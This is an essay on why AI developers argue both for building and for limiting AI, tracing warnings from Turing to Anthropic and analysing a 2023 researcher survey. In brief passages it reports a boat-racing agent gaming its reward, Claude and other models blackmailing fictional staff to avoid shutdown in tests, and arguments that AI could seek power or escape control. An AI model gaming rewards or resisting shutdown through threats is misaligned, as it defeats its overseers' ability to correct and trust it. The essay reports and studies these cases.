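# Why AI developers so often argue both for building AI and for limiting it

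## What the dual position says

The dual position is the view that people should build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and that it is dangerous enough to need limits. It is common among founders and researchers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They warn of catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had accepted in an interview that AI could escape human control. OpenAI was competing to build the strongest models at the time.

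Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one of the clearest short statements of the position in an October 2025 talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California. He published it as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in his newsletter, *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). Clark had been a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI soon after its founding, and he described himself as a sceptic by temperament whose doubts events had worn down. In 2012 a neural network that used more data and computing power than its rivals won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A few years later AlphaGo beat the best human Go player after practising for the equivalent of thousands of years. At OpenAI, Clark watched much the same approach produce the first two GPT language models. After a decade of watching such advances, he saw no technical obstacle ahead.

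He cited the industry's spending on training infrastructure as a sign that others agreed. It was tens of billions of dollars in 2025 and was expected to reach hundreds of billions the year after. This spending is good evidence that developers believe their own forecasts of AI's capabilities, but it doesn't indicate whether they believe their warnings.

Clark was also hopeful about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. But he added that "success isn't certain", and gave his reasons in the second half of the talk. Developers grow these systems more than they design them. They set up the starting conditions and a training process, and the result is too complex for anyone to have planned or to understand fully. Each larger system does better on tests of economically useful work and shows more signs of recognising what it is and when someone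 is testing it. Clark noted that these signs had jumped in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. He takes the behaviour as a symptom of something inside the system that nobody can yet explain or predict, and this worries him whether or not the system is conscious.

Clark's example of misalignment dates from December 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an AI agent that they and their colleagues had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent found a place where it could run over the same high-scoring barrel indefinitely, hitting walls and catching fire on every lap. Its score went up, but it never finished the race, so the designers didn't get what they wanted. Clark argued that a language model has the same problem when its developers reward it for some imperfect measure of being "helpful".

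The other source of fear was that AI systems might come to design their successors. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the full version as a system designing and developing its successor with no human help. Clark judged in 2025 that the industry had reached only "AI that improves bits of the next AI". Eight months later, in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025.

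Anthropic had also given a group of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. People had still picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. So the forecast in Clark's talk has held up well. Clark also said he could not rule out a darker possibility, that a system involved in designing its successor might one day have its own ideas about the design, but this remains a conjecture.

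Clark's requests were mild beside all this. He wanted the public to force AI companies to disclose economic data if people worry about jobs, monitoring results if they worry about children's mental health, and details of misbehaving systems if they worry about misalignment. He wanted developers to spend less time pressing their own scenarios on people and more time listening to unions, social groups and religious leaders. He expected a crisis and thought that disclosure rules should be in place before it came. He did not ask anyone to slow down, but by September 2026 he was discussing a slowdown and calling it a "collective action problem", meaning one that no company can solve by acting alone (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*).

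### Optimism about speed and optimism about outcome

Clark's title is puzzling partly because Clark uses "optimist" and "pessimist" in nearly the opposite way from most people. For Clark, a technology pessimist thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) is impossible. An optimist thinks that people can build it, that it will be powerful and confusing, and that it may come soon. By these definitions, someone who expects such a system within three years and expects it to kill everyone is an optimist, while someone who expects decades of useful, unremarkable software is a pessimist.

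Clark is optimistic about both the speed of AI progress and its outcome, but he is much more confident about the speed. He no longer doubts that AI will advance quickly, but he only hopes that it will go well, and he lists reasons for concern. His fear is consistent with his optimism about speed, since there is nothing to fear from a machine that will never work. A developer's confidence about next year's models is therefore a poor guide to how safe that developer thinks they will be.

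### Four claims

The dual position breaks down into four claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others:

1. Developers can build very powerful AI soon.
2. That AI could do great good.
3. It could also do catastrophic harm.
4. People who believe all this should still build it.

In its strongest sense, "very powerful" AI means superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the belief that superintelligence is close into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems that far surpass the ablest humans, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Williams points out that each prediction combines a view about the direction of change with a view about its speed and scale. Someone can agree that AI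 is taking over AI research and still doubt that superintelligence and a transformed world will follow within a few years.

The claim that AI could do great good is compatible with the claim that it could do catastrophic harm, because both are about what could happen. A forecaster can give a very good outcome 80%, a catastrophe 10%, and something in between the remaining 10%. More importantly, the good and the harm come from the same ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, used programming as the example in a lecture, devoted mainly to the benefits, at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026. Models that write better code are better at both defending computer systems and breaking into them, and nobody has found a way to get one skill without the other.

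Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has made both cases at length in two essays published fifteen months apart. Both start from a definition of "powerful AI" that he copied from the first essay into the second. It means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can use a computer as a person does, and can work alone for weeks on a task. Its owner can run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

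In his hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei asks what such a country could do for medicine. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology; CRISPR gene editing is an example. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or money. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years, for example, before anyone saw that it could edit genes. If talent limits the rate of discovery, millions of tireless, expert AI biologists, designing experiments and directing them through robots or human assistants, might raise it tenfold. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. Amodei stops at tenfold because experiments would still have to wait for cells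 to grow and patients to recover. He predicts that this progress would end most cancers and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make these predictions, and the tenfold figure is his guess as a former biologist. He is much less confident about politics, where he sees no strong reason to expect that AI will favour democracy or peace.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei treats the same country of geniuses as a security problem. He asks the reader to imagine that 50 million of these geniuses appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and to be the national security adviser who has to report on them. In that role, he would worry about five things. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might hire its citizens. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it only trades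 peacefully, it might put most people out of work or concentrate wealth so much that society breaks down. And the speed of change might do damage that nobody has foreseen.

Amodei cites experiments to support his concern about hostile aims. When researchers told Claude in a test that they were about to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown, and models from the other major developers often did the same. Critics call such tests artificial. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. That is a fair reason to keep looking for them, but it doesn't show how often a model would behave this way outside a test. For terrorism, he argues instead from human behavior. People with the skill to make a biological weapon rarely want to, because they tend to be stable and have careers to lose, while those who want to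 usually lack the skill. He argues that an AI that coaches anyone through the work would remove this accidental protection.

Amodei does not think disaster is likely by default, and he calls the odds "good" if people act carefully. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) treated his January essay as a sequel to the hopeful one, as Amodei does. In 2024 he said he mostly gives warnings in public because market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever he says, while the risks depend on what people do about them. He added that a company that keeps praising its own product sounds like a propagandist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls the whole outlook the "duality of risk and benefit".

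### Who rejects which claim

Three other positions sit close to this one, and each parts from it at a different claim.

Some people want to build AI without special limits. The best known is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) presents technology as the main source of human progress, and Fortune (2023) quoted his line that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Like effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, he expects good outcomes. He largely dismisses the claim about catastrophic harm.

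Others accept that very powerful AI is possible, and many of them would welcome its benefits, but they think it is so dangerous that nobody should build it, at least with present methods. Their usual argument, as Amodei describes it, is that developers train AI on a wide range of goals, and gaining power helps with almost any goal, so training will teach the system to seek power and it will eventually take power from us. He objects that this assumes a machine with a single fixed purpose, when actual models pick up a jumble of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He concludes that misalignment is a real risk but far from certain. Both sides take the harm seriously but disagree about how likely it is.

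A third group doubts the first claim because it sees AI as an ordinary technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything without being anything like a separate species. Narayanan still holds this view despite rapid progress since then, but he writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He reasons that AI will take over any task that people can specify, while people keep the loosely defined work in between, and that this human bottleneck also keeps humans in control. Full recursive self-improvement would remove the bottleneck, so Narayanan considers a closed loop of AI building AI a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the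 amount of computing power, which means a leading sceptic and a worried developer can want a limit in the same place.

### The claim about building

Among people who take catastrophic harm seriously, most of the disagreement is about whether they should be building AI at all. Believing that AI could do both great good and great harm does not settle the question, because delay would postpone the benefits while haste would increase the danger. Anyone who concludes that "we should build it" also needs a premise about what would happen otherwise.

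*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its model's values, acknowledges that the company is in a "peculiar position" because it is developing what it believes may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. The document denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that place to others who care less. Amodei believes it is coming regardless. He calls the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that rival companies and authoritarian governments would carry on.

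Suppose two people agree about what AI might do for medicine, and both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks it would rise to 15% if careful people refused to work on AI, because careless people would take their place. The other thinks it would fall to 5%, because fewer companies would be in the race, with less money and talent behind it. So the first has a reason to join a frontier developer and the second has a reason to stay away. They disagree about how one more careful competitor affects the race, and further evidence that AI is dangerous will not settle that.

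Askell and colleagues concede a good deal to the second person. They write that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure, and that many good and reasonable people disagree with Anthropic's strategy. Taken at face value, the company's defence is that building AI is the best choice available in a bad situation that it did not create alone. How bad the situation is and how much Anthropic adds to it are factual questions, and the company has an obvious interest in particular answers to both.

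A developer who accepts the bet that careful people should take part in building AI must still decide how far ahead to go and what to give up in order to go more slowly. In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whose posts Willison (2026) reproduced, proposed a test for any developer who says that AI progress should slow down. If that developer has the best model, it should bar itself from using the model for frontier AI research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stay where it was, and no company would gain a dangerous lead. Howard does not want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. He complained that Anthropic did the reverse of his proposal by using its top model for its own frontier research while restricting others. However, rivals with access to the best model might soon build a better one, and they would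 then have to accept the same rule.

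## How often builders of AI have warned about it, from Turing to Anthropic

The view that AI should be both built and limited is older than any company whose leaders now hold it. Alan Turing described the danger on British radio in 1951, when only a handful of electronic computers existed. Norbert Wiener warned of it in 1960, I. J. Good in 1965 and Bill Joy in 2000, followed by the founders of most of today's frontier developers. They agreed much more about the danger than about how to respond to it.

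### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing had designed one of Britain's first computers and was working with another, in Manchester, when he gave his 1951 BBC talk. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) compares it with the other four in the series. In one of those, the physicist Douglas Hartree assured listeners that a computer only does what its programmer has thought out for it. Turing agreed that a machine follows its orders, but he saw no reason to assume that the people giving the orders know what will result. He said that if a machine came to think better than people do, they should feel greatly humbled, even if they could keep the machines subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks, 2019). He was blunter in another 1951 lecture, where he said he expected thinking machines to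 outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser, 2012).

Turing made the same prediction as today's developers, who also call for limits. He proposed no rule or limit in the passages that later writers quote, and he carried on with his research.

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, he started from a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat the person who had written it. He concluded that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and that they act so fast that people may work out what a machine is doing only after it has finished. An off switch is then little help,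 because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to a nerve disease in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they get no information back about where their limbs are.

He also worried about the goals people give machines. An owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If the rules of a war game do not match what the country wants, a machine that learns to fight from the game may win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival. The boat-racing agent in Clark's talk failed in the same way 56 years later.

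Wiener recommended that people's understanding of their machines advance as fast as the machines' performance, and he rejected the "naive assumption" that faster use of new powers is always better. This is close to what Amodei now calls pacing, deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. But Wiener did not say who should do the slowing.

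In a passage from the 1940s that Radical Notes reprints as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener wrote that he and his colleagues could not suppress the new science of cybernetics, since that would only leave it to less responsible people. Many developers now give this as their reason for building AI. Wiener concluded instead that scientists should explain the work to a large public and keep their own research as far as possible from war and exploitation.

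Good was a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he described how superintelligence might come about. Once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one like a human baby at many times the cost, and then a baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate that machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

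His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Such a machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything else, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. With the condition included, Good comes close to the full dual position, that the machine could save humanity and could escape control, and that people should build it soon.

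Good later changed his mind. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiography for an award ceremony. Nobody read it aloud there, but Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant. In it Good recalled his opening sentence, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Amodei argues from the same premise about competition that careful companies should stay in the race.

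### Joy and Yudkowsky

Bill Joy co-founded Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and was a principal developer of the Java programming language. Unlike Turing, Wiener and Good, he had a commercial stake in computing. Wired published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought was enough for robots to match human intelligence. He wrote that he felt "very uncomfortable" that he might be making tools for building the technology that would replace humans.

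Joy most feared things that copy themselves, whether engineered germs, microscopic machines or robots. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. Joy thought that knowledge alone might eventually be enough to misuse the newer technologies. He also wrote that "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers", but many critics now accuse AI companies of publicizing them for profit.

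Joy proposed relinquishment, or giving up research on the most dangerous of these technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered him that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), arguing that the technologies were inevitable and should be managed through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In principle, Joy no longer supported both building and limiting the most dangerous technologies, since he wanted work on them to stop. But he kept working on software, which he still thought made the world safer, and wrote that he would be obliged to stop if he came to believe otherwise.

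As a teenager in the 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted someone to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to help do it. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he dropped that assumption and came to think that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so someone would have to give it a good one, and nobody knew how. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky now argues that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

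Few people shared Yudkowsky's worry at first. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a co-founder of the forecasting project AI Impacts recalls that about twenty of them lived near the southern end of San Francisco Bay in 2009. But the group ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, through which the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning people about superintelligence, had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, partly by getting people like Altman interested in it.

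### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had argued at the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. In a 2011 interview, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction soon after reaching roughly human level, he said the probability might be 5% or 50% and that nobody had a good estimate.

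Hassabis's known warnings start later. According to a 2017 *Vanity Fair* account, Elon Musk told him in 2012 that a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to go if AI turned on them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale, evidently because they thought Google, too, would need oversight.

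Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, did not think a board at Google was enough. In August 2014 he wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he called it probably the biggest existential threat. He feared both AI itself and whoever would own it. In a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes in *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, he complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and described its philosophy as "one mind to rule the world".

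Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, when he published two blog posts called "Machine intelligence" in early 2015. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that it could be dangerous without being evil, because it might need resources that people were using. He thought it could also solve many of humanity's problems, but he did not think it would do so by default.

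In the second post, Altman proposed a new US agency that would watch for groups training such systems. Companies would periodically show the agency what their systems could do. Past a certain point, the rules might restrict the work to computers cut off from any network and require human approval for every round of self-improvement. Developers would also have to let outsiders review parts of their code. He hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He thanked seven people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei.

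Altman's post did not identify the good guys, but he proposed some in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015 (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He had decided that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would get start-up-style pay. A month later, he said the mission would be to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, because distributing power seemed safest (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). In November, the month before OpenAI launched, he planned to write into the bylaws that the board must consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published.

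Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander objected to its openness in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He asked readers to imagine people in the 1910s and 1920s planning for the atomic bomb, and to consider whether they would have wanted everyone to have one. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and its research director, discussed the essay in an email to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman in January 2016, within a month of the launch. He explained that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything might help someone unscrupulous who had a great deal of hardware. He thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, which qualified the openness that had set the company apart from Google.

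Distrust soon spread inside OpenAI as well. In September 2017 Sutskever emailed Musk, reminding him of Musk's own fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" and objecting that the control Musk wanted would let him do the same. Musk also tried to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, which he called OpenAI's only hope of matching Google, according to emails reported by Fortune (2024). He left in February 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the next year (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Musk later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning the nonprofit mission, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

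Two months after the verdict, Musk told the editor of *The Economist* that backing OpenAI to balance Google may have done the opposite of what he wanted. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he thought the founding of OpenAI and the later split that produced Anthropic had sped up the race. Musk runs a competitor to both companies, so he has reason to regret them, but he was also questioning his own judgement, since he helped start OpenAI.

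### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Amodei was concerned about AI risk before he worked in the technology industry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, dates this concern to October 2013, when Amodei took part in a long strategy discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. By July 2017 Amodei was leading a very small safety team at OpenAI. He said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would lose out, and hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate as their number grew.

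The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that OpenAI might avoid a catastrophic race by building a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to other questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander describes years of conflict between Amodei's faction, which prioritized safety, and Brockman's, which prioritized the business. He says Brockman's side usually won. This account relies on the memories of people who took Amodei's side, and Alexander is arguing a case. Still, it is consistent with Amodei and several senior colleagues, including his sister Daniela and Clark, leaving around the end of 2020 and founding Anthropic in 2021.

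Amodei has described the break a little differently. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that he had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling AI, and pointed out that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He objected to how the company went about it and questioned whether its leaders' stated reasons were sincere. He decided it was more productive to build his own company than to keep arguing against someone else's vision. The founders of Anthropic therefore agreed with OpenAI that someone should build the technology and sell it.

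Sutskever stayed at OpenAI for three more years. In July 2023 he and Jan Leike announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence. They wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. That November, as a board member, he voted to remove Altman as chief executive. The board explained publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Sutskever publicly regretted his part, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the following month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to release nothing before it, so that commercial pressure would not distract them.

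OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with superintelligence, Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders, and Sutskever tried to remove the head of OpenAI before starting his own company. Musk founded xAI in 2023, after losing his fight for control of OpenAI. Each time, people who thought the existing developers were unsafe added another company competing to build the technology. Whether that lowers the risk depends on whether someone else would build it anyway.

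### The two statements of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not. More than a thousand people had signed by the end of March, when the letter drew wide attention, and more than 30,000 eventually did. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, and Musk. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign, and no leading developer paused.

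Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date. He announced it in July, when Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity while racing each other to build it. A six-month pause would have suited a newcomer with no large model of its own. But Musk had been giving the same warning since 2014, so he did not invent it to help xAI. Commercial interest and sincere concern are both plausible motives for the letter.

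The other statement came out on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Its single sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it at publication. This time the heads of the leading developers, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed. So did Legg, Sutskever, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another neural-network pioneer, who had just left Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was one of the few senior executives from the largest technology companies to sign.

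The May statement is the most explicit joint warning AI developers have ever given, though it committed them to nothing. The three chief executives signed it but did not sign the March letter, which called for a pause of at least six months. This is consistent with the dual position, since a person can fear extinction and still think a sudden pause is a bad remedy. It is also consistent with wanting credit for concern without giving anything up.

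### Warnings and founding dates

People often accuse AI companies of inventing the danger to make their products sound powerful. This can be checked by comparing dates. The table gives each person's earliest clear warning mentioned above, next to the founding date of any company or institute that the warning might have promoted.

| Who | Early dated warning | Organisation to promote | Which came first |
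|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | May 1951 | None | Nothing to promote |
| Norbert Wiener | 1960, with related worries in the 1940s | None | Nothing to promote |
| I. J. Good | 1965 as a condition; 1998 as a prediction | None | Nothing to promote |
| Bill Joy | April 2000 | Sun Microsystems, 1982 | Company, though it did not sell advanced AI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Early 2000s | Singularity Institute, 2000 | Institute, a nonprofit |
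| Shane Legg | 2008 | DeepMind, 2010 | Warning, by about two years |
| Demis Hassabis | 2012, in private | DeepMind, 2010 | Company |
| Dario Amodei | October 2013 | Anthropic, 2021 | Warning, by more than seven years |
| Elon Musk | August 2014 | OpenAI, December 2015; xAI, March 2023 | Warning, though he had already invested in DeepMind |
| Sam Altman | February 2015 | OpenAI, December 2015 | Warning, by ten months |
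| Ilya Sutskever | January 2016, in private; July 2023, in public | OpenAI, December 2015; Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | After OpenAI, before Safe Superintelligence |

The accusation that AI builders warn of danger to promote their products is wrong in its simple form. Turing, Wiener and Good described the danger decades before anyone could sell AI. Alexander argues that the company leaders who now give warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. This is clearly true of Amodei, and the best evidence of this kind is a discussion he took part in in 2013, when he had no AI company or job in the industry and was talking to people who already agreed that the subject mattered. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that these concerns go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes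 exaggerate them to promote a product.

The ten months are weaker evidence of Altman's sincerity than they seem, because he emailed Musk about starting an AI project only three months after his first post. Musk was by then the most famous person warning about AI, and he became one of OpenAI's main funders. Some critics suspect that Altman was already courting him when he wrote the posts. The posts don't prove or disprove this, although their detailed proposals for regulation would have been an odd way to flatter an investor. The known warnings from Hassabis and Sutskever began after they had founded a company. That doesn't make the warnings insincere, since people often think harder about a technology once they are working on it, but the dates can't be used to show that the two men had no commercial motive.

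Even an early warning shows only what someone believed at the time. Altman may have been frightened in 2015 and may find the same words useful today. Sincere fear can also help a company raise money and hire people, and it was the main reason Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were founded. Once a company is running, no one can tell from the date of a warning which of these motives is behind it.

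The table lists only people who gave warnings, so it also cannot show how common the dual position is among AI builders. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has dismissed such fears since at least 2016. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, or arriving fast. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, now runs an AI company and is not worried either, as Alexander notes.

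Many of the people in the table took both their hopes and their fears about AI from the same small circle. Good had discussed intelligent machines with Turing during the war. Yudkowsky built on Good's work, argued with Amodei in 2013 and influenced Altman. Amodei read Altman's drafts. Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, in the message where he compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Altman praised the book in his first post. The eleven similar warnings are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if each person had reached them alone.

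## How belief in AI's power produces both hope and fear

The simplest explanation for why developers argue both for building AI and for limiting it is that their hope and fear rest on the same belief, that AI will be very powerful. Someone who expects AI to do a century of biology in a decade has far more to hope for and to fear than someone who expects it to matter about as much as the spreadsheet did.

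A small model makes this more exact. Let M be the size of AI's impact on the world, in any unit, and let p be the probability that the impact is good. The expected benefit is then pM and the expected harm is (1 − p)M. For a fairly optimistic person, whose p is 0.9, the numbers come out like this:

| Size of impact (M) | Expected benefit (pM) | Expected harm ((1 − p)M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
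| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 |

The chance of a bad result is 10% in both the top and bottom rows, so someone who moves from one to the other hasn't become more pessimistic. But the expected harm and the expected benefit are both a hundred times larger in the bottom row. A 10% chance of a bad result is an ordinary business risk for a new office program, but for something as big as the Industrial Revolution it is a reason to want international rules, even for a person who thinks it will probably go well.

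Among other simplifications, the model uses the same M for good and bad outcomes, although a catastrophe may be far worse than a success is good. If it is k times as bad, the expected harm becomes (1 − p)kM, which exceeds the expected benefit when p is 0.9 and k is more than 9. Human extinction could easily be that bad, because it would also end every benefit that people might have enjoyed later. M cancels out of this comparison, so a person who comes to think AI is more powerful will see higher stakes but has no new reason to think the benefits outweigh the harms, or the reverse.

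It's also possible that p depends on M. More powerful systems may be harder to understand and correct, so p might fall from 0.9 to 0.5 as M rises from 10 to 100. Expected benefit would then rise from 9 to 50 while expected harm rose from 1 to 50, so fear would grow much faster than hope. Developers who want safety work to keep up with capability worry about roughly this.

The model also doesn't explain why anyone builds AI. M and p describe how the technology turns out for the world, and one person's decision to work on it may hardly change M or p.

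### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Most of the early warnings came from one small circle, so surveys of ordinary AI researchers are a better test of whether belief in AI's power leads to both hope and fear. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed about 18,500 people in October 2023 who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

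The researchers asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. They defined it as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (such as human extinction).

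About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents therefore expected AI to go well but also took seriously the possibility of an extremely bad outcome. Of the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, and the mean was 9% because one in ten respondents put it at 25% or more.

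The question is an imperfect test of the model. Grace and colleagues told everyone to assume that the machines would exist, so they largely fixed M and measured p. The answers show that people who grant this premise often have both hope and fear, but they can't show that people who reject it have neither.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell slightly. That looks more like a fall in M than a change in p, which would have raised one probability and lowered the other. But the medians hardly moved, so the change may come from a small number of people with strong views.

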